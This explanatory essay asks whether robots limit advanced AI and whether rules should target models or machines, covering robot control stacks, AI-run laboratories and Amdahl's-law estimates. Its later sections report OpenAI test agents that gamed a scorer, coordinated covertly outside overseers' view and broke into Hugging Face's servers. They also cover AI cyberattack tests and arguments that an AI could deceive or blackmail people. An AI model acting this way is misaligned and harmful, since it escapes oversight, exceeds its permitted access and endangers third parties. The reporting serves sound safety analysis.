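# Whether Advanced AI Is Limited by Its Access to Robots, and Whether Rules Should Target Models or Machines

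## Core models, robots and the claims in dispute

AI systems now prove major theorems, while robots still struggle with ordinary housework. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* reports that the most striking progress of the past year was in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. The California company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it had to make beds, fold towels and tidy up, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. In Figure's own comparison, the robot completed whole tasks in unfamiliar settings 56% of the time when its software had first learned from data on human behaviour, and 9% of the time when it had not. People who work on AI safety and regulation disagree about whether robots' lag behind other AI systems protects anyone.

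On one view, an AI system can do little harm without machines to act through, so robots set the real limit on what it can do. On the opposing view, a capable system doesn't need a body, because it can act through computer networks, money and people. In this dispute, the core model is the large general-purpose AI model that does the reasoning, considered apart from any machine it controls. A frontier model is a core model among the most capable of its time. Physical platforms are machines that software can use to act on the world, such as robots, vehicles, drones and automated laboratories. Embodiment connects a core model to a physical platform, so that the model's outputs become movements.

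Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI scene that humanoid robots will soon cook, clean, carry things and build more of themselves. Newman also notes that nearly all the visible progress in AI has happened inside computers. The public can't try out a robot the way it can try ChatGPT, and a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

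### Three claims

People often argue that because AI is only software, it can't get very far or do much damage until it has robots, so the law should target robots. This argument contains three separate claims, and a person can accept any one while rejecting the others.

The learning claim is that a model needs a body to become highly capable. Sexton (2025) reports in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that some researchers think artificial general intelligence requires embodied AI. If they are right, runaway self-improvement by AI could not begin until robots match people in spatial understanding and motor skill.

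This dispute is partly about definitions. If "general intelligence" includes loading a dishwasher, then a model without a body lacks it, but nothing follows about what that model can do on a computer. The claim that matters for safety is that never having pushed, dropped or broken anything prevents a model from learning enough about the world to do, say, original engineering. Evidence can settle that claim, but not which definition to use.

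The harm claim is that a model, however capable, needs physical platforms to do great harm. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) come close to this claim in *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy, when they write that purely virtual AI can cause harm, but "not directly in the physical world". The word "directly" matters because a model can also affect the physical world indirectly, through a person who follows its instructions or a factory that accepts its order by email. Anyone who holds the harm claim has to show that all such routes are too weak or too easy to block, since a single route that works would refute it.

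The priority claim is that rules should target either models or machines first. It is a claim about what governments should do, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Even if the danger lies in robots, someone who worries only about them may still want rules on models, because a physical injury can begin with a fault in the model. Perlo and colleagues report that commercial robots inherit language models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Rules on machines will also still prevent injuries if a model can do terrible damage without a robot, since robots will still run into people. Perlo and colleagues want safeguards for the model, the application and the organisation that uses it. They concentrate on the last two, while granting that many of the risks they list extend those of AI without a body.

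### One instruction, from words to motors

Which part of a robot a rule would affect depends on how the robot works. A modern robot is a stack of programs and parts that run at very different speeds. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the upper part of the stack in Google DeepMind's system, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives the speeds of the lower part in Figure's humanoid. Suppose someone says to such a robot, "put the cup in the sink".

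The core model, or a version of it adapted for robots, receives the words along with video from the robot's cameras. It identifies the cup and the sink, then breaks the job into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, walk to the sink, lower it, let go. In DeepMind's design, it hands each step to another program and uses the video to check whether the step worked or needs another try. That other program can be replaced. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) ran the same planner with a real robot, a simulated one, and a person controlling the robot remotely.

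The robot action model, which engineers often call a vision-language-action model, turns a step such as "pick up the cup" into movement. It takes in camera images and the current step and outputs target positions for the joints. Figure's version does this 200 times a second for the whole body, down to individual fingers. Cameras in the palms keep the cup in view when the hand hides it from the cameras in the head, and fingertip sensors register forces as small as three grams. In Figure's robot, the layer above sends numerical codes for the goal instead of written steps, but the division of work is much the same.

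The next layer down is a low-level controller, which turns the target positions into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright as the weight of the cup shifts its balance. Figure's controller is a small neural network that was trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and in simulation. It replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. The commands go to the actuators, the parts that turn a signal into motion or force, such as the motor in an elbow. Sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats. If the errand takes twenty seconds, the planner may issue five or six instructions, while the action model sets joint targets 4,000 times and the controller sends 20,000 rounds of motor commands.

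The split exists because planning a movement and making it are different skills. When nine leading models had to drive a simulated robot body themselves, none completed any of 16 full jobs, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Передовые гуманоидные роботы уже трудятся на заводах Mercedes-Benz* (2026), describes the same split in humanoids that sort parts on car production lines, where one DeepMind model follows the progress of the task and another moves the arm and hand. A person can also stand in for the upper layers by controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes Neo, a home robot that attempts chores while someone in a virtual-reality headset steers it.

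Different kinds of rule act on different layers:

| Layer | Rules that would act on it |
|---|---|
| Core model | Duties on developers who train above a set amount of computation; tests before release; limits on who may use the model |
| Robot action model | Certification for particular settings, such as homes or hospitals; tests of whether it carries out dangerous commands |
| Low-level controller | Caps on speed and force; an automatic stop when a person comes close |
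| Actuators and sensors | Export controls on parts; requirements for a physical off switch |
| The platform as a whole | Registration, licences for owners, caps on numbers, liability for injuries |

A rule on the core model applies to every machine that relies on that model, and to every use of the model that involves no machine. A rule on the controller covers one type of machine, but it applies regardless of who or what sends the commands. For example, a cap on arm speed works the same whether the command came from a frontier model, a teleoperator or an intruder with the password.

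Some safeguards could be placed in more than one layer of a robot's system. Hansen and Xu found that DeepMind's planner, the top layer, can halt a humanoid when a person is nearby and let it resume once the area is clear. A machine-safety rule might require that protection in a lower layer. When it exists only in the planner, replacing the planner removes it.

It also matters where each layer runs. A company can cut off a customer whose robot uses a core model in the company's data centre. But DeepMind also makes an action model that runs on the robot, with no internet connection, and adapts to a new two-armed machine within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Running offline is convenient where connections are poor, as Parada says, but a rule that relies on the provider to switch off the model would not work on that robot.

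### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for the pattern that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find hard to do in their heads, and drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but could not box the cats until the 2010s.

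Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, traced the idea to early AI research. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers and were shocked by the results. The reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do it superbly and without effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they hadn't noticed because they had nothing to compare themselves with.

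Moravec expected the gap described by his paradox to close. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times too weak for perception and movement, but thought hardware would catch up in less than fifty years. He tentatively predicted that robots would combine human-like perception with superhuman reasoning in the 2030s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also questions whether the paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on but doesn't predict which ones will turn out to be easy.

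Recent robots give some support to that doubt. Running is at least as ancient as grasping, so on the evolutionary account it should be at least as hard to build. Yet Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot has run 100 metres faster than any human, while a founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence calls picking up a Coke can "very, very difficult". Practice may be a better explanation. A floor stays still, so a simulated robot can fit years of walking practice into a few hours. A hammer twists and slips in the hand, and small errors in the simulation spoil the training. If that is right, what is hard for machines depends on what they can practise easily, and that can change much faster than evolution did.

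### Blocking and delaying

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits overall progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. People who call robots the bottleneck for AI may mean that the shortage blocks progress, so that no amount of money, time or ingenuity can overcome it, or that it only delays progress. The hammer is an example of delay. Where simulation fails, companies can pay people to demonstrate a task or let robots learn by trial and error. Understanding AI describes these methods as much slower and more expensive, which implies that they are possible. A permanent block on skilled robot hands looks unlikely because human hands exist and obey the same physics. The length of the delay is still an open question, and it matters for planning, since a hundred-year delay is effectively a block to anyone planning for 2035, but a five-year delay is not.

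Even a long delay protects people only if the harm has to pass through robots. Harm by a given route becomes possible once the last thing it requires has arrived, and the earliest harm comes by whichever route opens first:

earliest date = the earlier of (core model and robots both ready) and (core model and some other means both ready)

In a hypothetical case, a dangerous core model arrives in 2028 and adequate robots arrive in 2040. If the model could do the damage only through robots, the danger would begin in 2040, and the twelve-year delay would help a government a great deal if it used the time. If the model could also do the damage through computer networks, which already exist, the danger would begin in 2028, and slow progress in robotics would not delay it.

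### Three grades of harm

Whether a model could cause harm without robots depends on how severe the harm is. The least severe level considered here is a catastrophe in which thousands or millions of people die or suffer badly, but governments survive and can respond. A model might need to contribute only once to such an event, with people doing the physical work.

Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, replace or switch off the AI systems whose decisions shape their lives. It need not involve any deaths. Moravec fairly cheerfully imagined a version in which machines run the companies, do the research and move production into space, while humanity lives on in a subsidised nature preserve. His version depends on excellent robots. Control could also be lost earlier, through software that manages money, orders and security, while people still drive the lorries and repair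 the power lines.

The case that robots limit advanced AI is strongest for human extinction, which is harder to cause than the deaths of many people because it requires reaching everyone, including those on remote islands. To outlast humanity, an AI system would also need a way to run power stations and replace failed chips without human engineers, which gives it a reason to wait for robots. That reason would not apply to a system indifferent to its own survival, or to a person who used one to kill everyone.

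## What a model can learn and discover without physical contact

The learning claim, that a model needs a body to become highly capable, is decades older than language models. Its best-known advocate is Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and founder of several robotics companies. In the 1980s, AI researchers mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols such as "box" and "banana", and only the programmer knew what the symbols stood for. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. Such a system needs sensors and actuators, and Brooks wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". It has to extract all its knowledge from the sensors and express all its goals as physical action.

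Like Moravec, Brooks argued partly from evolution. Because abstract skills appeared so late, he reasoned, language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can move about and react. The rest of his case came from robots such as Allen. The first layer of Allen's program treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so it sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried off. A second layer made it wander, and a third steered it towards distant places.

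Brooks also considered the objection that, since evolution sped up once it had symbols, perhaps AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the slow part. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That is a reasonable answer about mobile robots, but a program that proves theorems doesn't need to move through the physical world.

If Brooks was right, abstract thought should develop late and build on bodily skill. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) describes a plan for a robot based on this principle. It would have vision, hearing and hands, and would learn to "think" by progressing from bodily experience to increasingly abstract tasks.

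### What the other critics expected

*How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), by the Zurich roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, argues more narrowly that bodies do part of the work that people credit to brains. A favourite example is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because the weight and length of the legs make them swing at the right moment. On this view, even the cleverest software will control a body badly if it was designed without regard to that body. The argument has no bearing on whether the same software can do algebra.

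The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went much further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that human understanding rests on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people have but have not written down. A person walking into a restaurant knows at once which few facts matter, and Dreyfus held that no list of rules could supply this knowledge because each rule would need more rules about when to apply it. He expected programs to fail at everyday language and at any problem where nobody had already picked out the relevant facts. In the 1992 edition, he extended the argument to neural networks, writing that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body that could get hurt.

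Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for a decade before starting his own company, thinks that predicting words teaches a model too little about how objects behave. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He thinks an AI system needs a world model, a part that predicts what will happen next if the system takes a given action. Without one, he expects language models to remain poor at planning in the physical world and to fall short of human-level intelligence however large they grow.

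Unlike Brooks, though, LeCun mostly proposes video as the remedy. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun's group released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. It then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings, which are scarce, to plan movements for a robot arm, so nearly all of its training took place without a body.

### Theorems without a body

*Symbols, patterns, and behavior* suggests picking a behaviour of interest and asking what mechanism produces it, instead of trying to define intelligence. This approach lets us judge the critics' predictions separately, and some have plainly failed.

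The first prediction to fail was that everyday language requires a body that can get hurt. Chatbots have no such body and handle everyday language well. LeCun was also wrong when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, models could correctly say what happens to the object. People seldom write this fact down, but a model can learn it from the many sentences that would make no sense if it were false.

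Then came the mathematics of late 2026:

- On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so as to satisfy a long list of small constraints, and held that any method must take exponentially longer as the variables multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof that a computer had checked. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model found with no human input.
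- On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum over the entries of a square table of numbers, as the table grows.
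- On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

These results refute the strong form of the thesis. AI systems produced original reasoning at the top of a difficult field without first learning to find their way around a kitchen, and they did so through the typed input and output that Brooks had dismissed.

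A defender of Brooks can reply that the models' grounding is second-hand, because they learned from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, and it may explain why the approach works at all. But if a model can benefit from other people's physical experience by reading about it, then not having a body doesn't limit what it can learn.

The theorems are much weaker evidence of what a model can discover in engineering or medicine, where a proof checker can't settle questions such as whether a new alloy will crack. Checking a proof requires no physical contact. A computer can verify each step, so a model can make an enormous number of attempts and get a reliable verdict on every one, which makes mathematics about the easiest subject for software to practise.

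### When knowledge has to come from experiments

OpenAI says in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, but that progress in biology depends on laboratory experiments, which take time and money. Investors have put $300 million into Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Liam Fedus argues that the internet is vast but finite, so AI must run real experiments to keep making discoveries, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025).

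This limit differs from the one in Brooks's thesis because having a body doesn't remove it. A chemist doesn't know the yield of an untried reaction either. Both the chemist and the model need a measurement, which a plate reader can provide without a walking robot.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. In economics, the marginal return to an input such as land or labour is the extra output from adding one more unit while everything else stays the same. For intelligence, the question is how much a more intelligent agent would add to a task that already has a very intelligent one working on it, and what else limits progress. The other factors Amodei listed include the speed of the outside world (cells, for example, can divide only so fast), missing data, the unpredictability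 of some systems, laws and habits, and the limits set by physics.

The AI that Amodei imagined had no body, but it could direct existing laboratory equipment through a computer. He guessed that it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He also expected it to get around some of the other limits on progress over time, for example by inventing faster experiments.

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how strongly the slow parts of a project hold back the whole:

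speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. Suppose 70% of a research project's time goes to reading, planning and analysis, and the other 30% to waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, then p = 0.7 and s = 100. The experiments still take 30% of the original time and the thinking takes 0.7%, so the whole project takes 30.7% of the original time, making it about 3.3 times faster. Speeding up the thinking further would hardly help, because the experiments would still take 30% of the original time.

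| Share of the time AI speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Pure mathematics sits near the bottom row, which goes some way to explaining why it moved so fast in 2026.

But an intelligent planner can also cut the number of experiments. If better planning removes two thirds of them, the waiting falls from 0.30 to 0.10 of the original time. The total falls to 0.107, which makes the project about 9.3 times faster, close to Amodei's guess. The increase from 3.3 to 9.3 requires no faster equipment or new robots. The 70% is only an illustration, and the real share varies hugely between fields. The formula also assumes that thinking and experiments happen one after the other, so running many experiments side by side would shorten the waiting further.

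### What happened when models directed laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines automated instruments with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle: represent what is known, choose an experiment, turn the choice into instructions for the machines, run it, analyse the data and update the model. The software doesn't need a language model to choose experiments, and many laboratories use older statistical methods. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that a laboratory that adds a language model still needs robotics, databases and measurement.

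The length of each cycle depends on the material. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets and ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. Experiments in biology usually take longer.

#### GPT-5 and the protein recipe

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the most fully documented case of a language model in charge of experiments, a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project aimed to make a protein cheaply without living cells. The method mixes DNA with lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, and adds salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the light.

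GPT-5 designed plates of several hundred tiny wells, with up to 78 different mixtures on each plate. A program rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. Robot arms then moved the plates between dispensers, incubators and readers at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds in six months, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's announcement gives larger totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more of it per litre.

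The first round may be better evidence than the record that a model can learn a good deal of practical biochemistry without physical contact. GPT-5 designed that round from its training alone, with no example recipe or earlier results, and some of the mixtures made protein. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao said that at the start she didn't know whether models could design a single experiment. GPT-5 also proposed several ingredients critical to the previous record before anyone had shown it the paper describing that record.

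It is harder to say how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the laboratory's procedure put the same amount of each into every mixture, so GPT-5 could lower their cost per gram only by raising the yield. Those fixed amounts were also smaller than in the earlier recipe. A rough calculation from the published prices suggests that this difference alone accounts for over $100 of the $276 saved per gram. The biggest jump in performance came just after people had improved the lysate and DNA and, at about the same time, had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival paper, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

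Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions that ran the machines, and people prepared, loaded and unloaded the supplies. When identical mixtures gave inconsistent yields in the first round, staff tested the liquids by hand and reformulated several of them. They also bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had requested. Smith and colleagues found basic errors in GPT-5's designs for only two of the 480 plates. One of the two contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion error.

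The results show why someone had to test the recipes experimentally. The winning recipe yielded about 3 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells, probably because less oxygen gets in. Another of the best recipes, tried on twelve other proteins, produced only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test.

Each mixture usually needed 20 hours in the incubator. If the plates in each round incubated side by side, six rounds would need five days of incubation in total, out of six months. Most of the six months therefore went on other things, such as preparing materials, queueing for machines and improving the method. More equipment and better organisation could shorten that time, but they could do much less for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

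#### Two projects in chemistry

In 2026 the chemistry company Molecule.one connected two frontier models to its automated laboratory, which its own AI system, Maria, directs. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the work with one of them, GPT-5.4. Researchers asked the system to improve any of several important reactions, and it generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the top few and picked four to test. In one, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that joins two kinds of drug building block and usually gives poor yields. After 10,080 reactions, the average yield had risen from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand at a larger scale, 11 improved. Experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved the third.

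That took three months. The newer project, with Google's Gemini 4, took 31 days, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, and included an instructive failure before it succeeded. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives the dates. The project began on October 2, and within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan for linking two common building blocks by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule. On October 12, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, which chemists then adjusted. The robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that.

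The nitrogen atom had not moved. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair had worked. After one of the two ingredients was replaced, 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded, as did six of the seven in the final round.

Applying the formula to this month gives a result much like Amodei's picture. A model that thought a hundred times faster would have saved about three days at the start and perhaps a little of the analysis time. Predicting the clash between the two ingredients would have saved most of the eight days between the plan and the failed result, as well as the investigation afterwards. Better judgement would therefore have saved more time in the laboratory than faster thinking, but whether a model can learn that judgement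 from text alone is still unsettled. Text was not enough in this case, though the chemists also missed the problem despite years of hands-on experience.

#### Errors that the instruments don't catch

Physical experiments correct some of a model's mistakes but not others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that an experiment shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the model's explanation of it. A model can run a sound procedure, get a real measurement and invent the explanation. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that researchers in the Gemini project found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited.

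Sometimes the result itself is in doubt. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

In other cases, the equipment is the main limitation. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks them for errors. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them* describes a Swedish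 system for studying yeast that, by contrast, produced more hypotheses than the researchers chose to test. It generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the researchers selected ones involving only five of them.

Better robots would take over some of the work people still do in these laboratories, such as loading supplies and repeating reactions at the bench. Writing the machine instructions, however, is a software job that Smith and colleagues chose not to give to GPT-5. People kept other steps partly for safety. In the GPT-5.4 project, chemists decided which proposals entered the laboratory, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment, and OpenAI lists these controls among its safeguards against misuse. Better robots would not remove these controls, because the laboratory's owner decides whether to keep them.

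## How a model without a body acts on the world

A core model outputs words and commands, so a person or machine has to carry out any physical step. In the protein and chemistry projects, laboratory staff and robot arms did so because the laboratories' owners had agreed to it. The harm claim, that a model needs physical platforms to do great harm, matters most where nobody has agreed, or where people don't know what they are helping with. A model without robots can still affect the world through computer networks, money, people, and equipment that software already controls.

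### The crime boss in prison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, think being digital hardly limits an AI. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), an online supplement to the book, argues that an AI can act beyond its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the internet. It can get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. With direct internet access, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. If it needed bodies, it could take over robots by hacking or by deceiving people, and AI companies might give it fleets of robots anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent AI might be able to do without robots if it had a couple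 of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Like a crime boss in prison, an AI system could give orders without being physically present. But people obey the boss because of what he built up while he was free, usually lieutenants, money and a reputation for punishing those who cross him. An AI system looking for accomplices would start with none of these. It could, however, run as thousands of copies and hold thousands of conversations at once, which no prisoner can do.

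The main objection is that people, unlike a robot's motors, can refuse an instruction, do the job badly, notice that something is wrong or call the police. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people with such doubts fail to imagine the AI being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place. That may be true of a superintelligence, but nobody can test it yet. Researchers can test what existing models achieve by each route, and in 2026 they learned a good deal, some of it by accident.

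### Computer networks

The objection is weakest for computer networks, because a model can carry out an entire break-in without an accomplice. The only physical work is keeping the computers powered and connected, which data-centre staff do regardless of what the machines are running.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

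OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to break in, so the task is impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. By July 13, five days after the first message, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

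Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer improperly, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. "Recruiter" agents found others with little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly to look for clues about the scorer.

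The agents organised a large project, divided up the work and broke into a real company without any human accomplice. They still depended on OpenAI's computers and the budgets it had set. The attack faded on July 12, after many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators, and the break-in had revealed little of use about the scorer.

The incident also suggests that people may not notice what AI agents are doing in time to stop it. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so the staff who might have stopped them either hadn't noticed or hadn't managed to. Even after the incident, there were too many transcripts for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although instances of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers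 couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the same kind of skill under controlled conditions. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model AISI had tested finished a much more weakly defended network in only 3 of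 10 attempts.

Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details. The network was small, and the models had only one narrow goal. However, the models had no internet access, which made the test harder.

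In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. Help Net Security quotes him as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

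AI models do not yet seem able to breach the best-defended targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests using real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

A network attack does physical harm indirectly, by cutting people off from things they depend on. On November 27, 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, announced that some of its online services were disrupted. The cause was a cyberattack, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled. The government hasn't said who was responsible or which tools they used. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that payments continued and that the department promised not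 to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. If the payments had stopped for a month, some people would have gone without food or heating. Staff can reduce this kind of harm by restoring the system or sending out cheques by hand.

### Paid work and money

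A model can also do ordinary work for pay and use the money to order physical goods or services. Employees of the seller, the factory and the courier company then do the physical work as part of their normal jobs. The model doesn't need to persuade them, because businesses fill orders from strangers every day.

The best evidence on whether AI can earn money is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

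That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the index tests only the work. The agent receives a brief and the files it needs, and doesn't have to find the client, agree a price, pass an identity check or get the money out of an account. If a thousand copies of a model with a 41.3% success rate each attempted one $200 job a day, they would produce 413 acceptable jobs a day, worth $82,600 before computing costs. The other 587 would draw enough complaints to get most freelance accounts closed. A more careful system would take only the kinds of job it does well, which would earn less but attract less attention.

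But a single accepted $200 job would cover the typical cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in the AISI test. A model that had broken into a company's systems might steal money instead of earning it.

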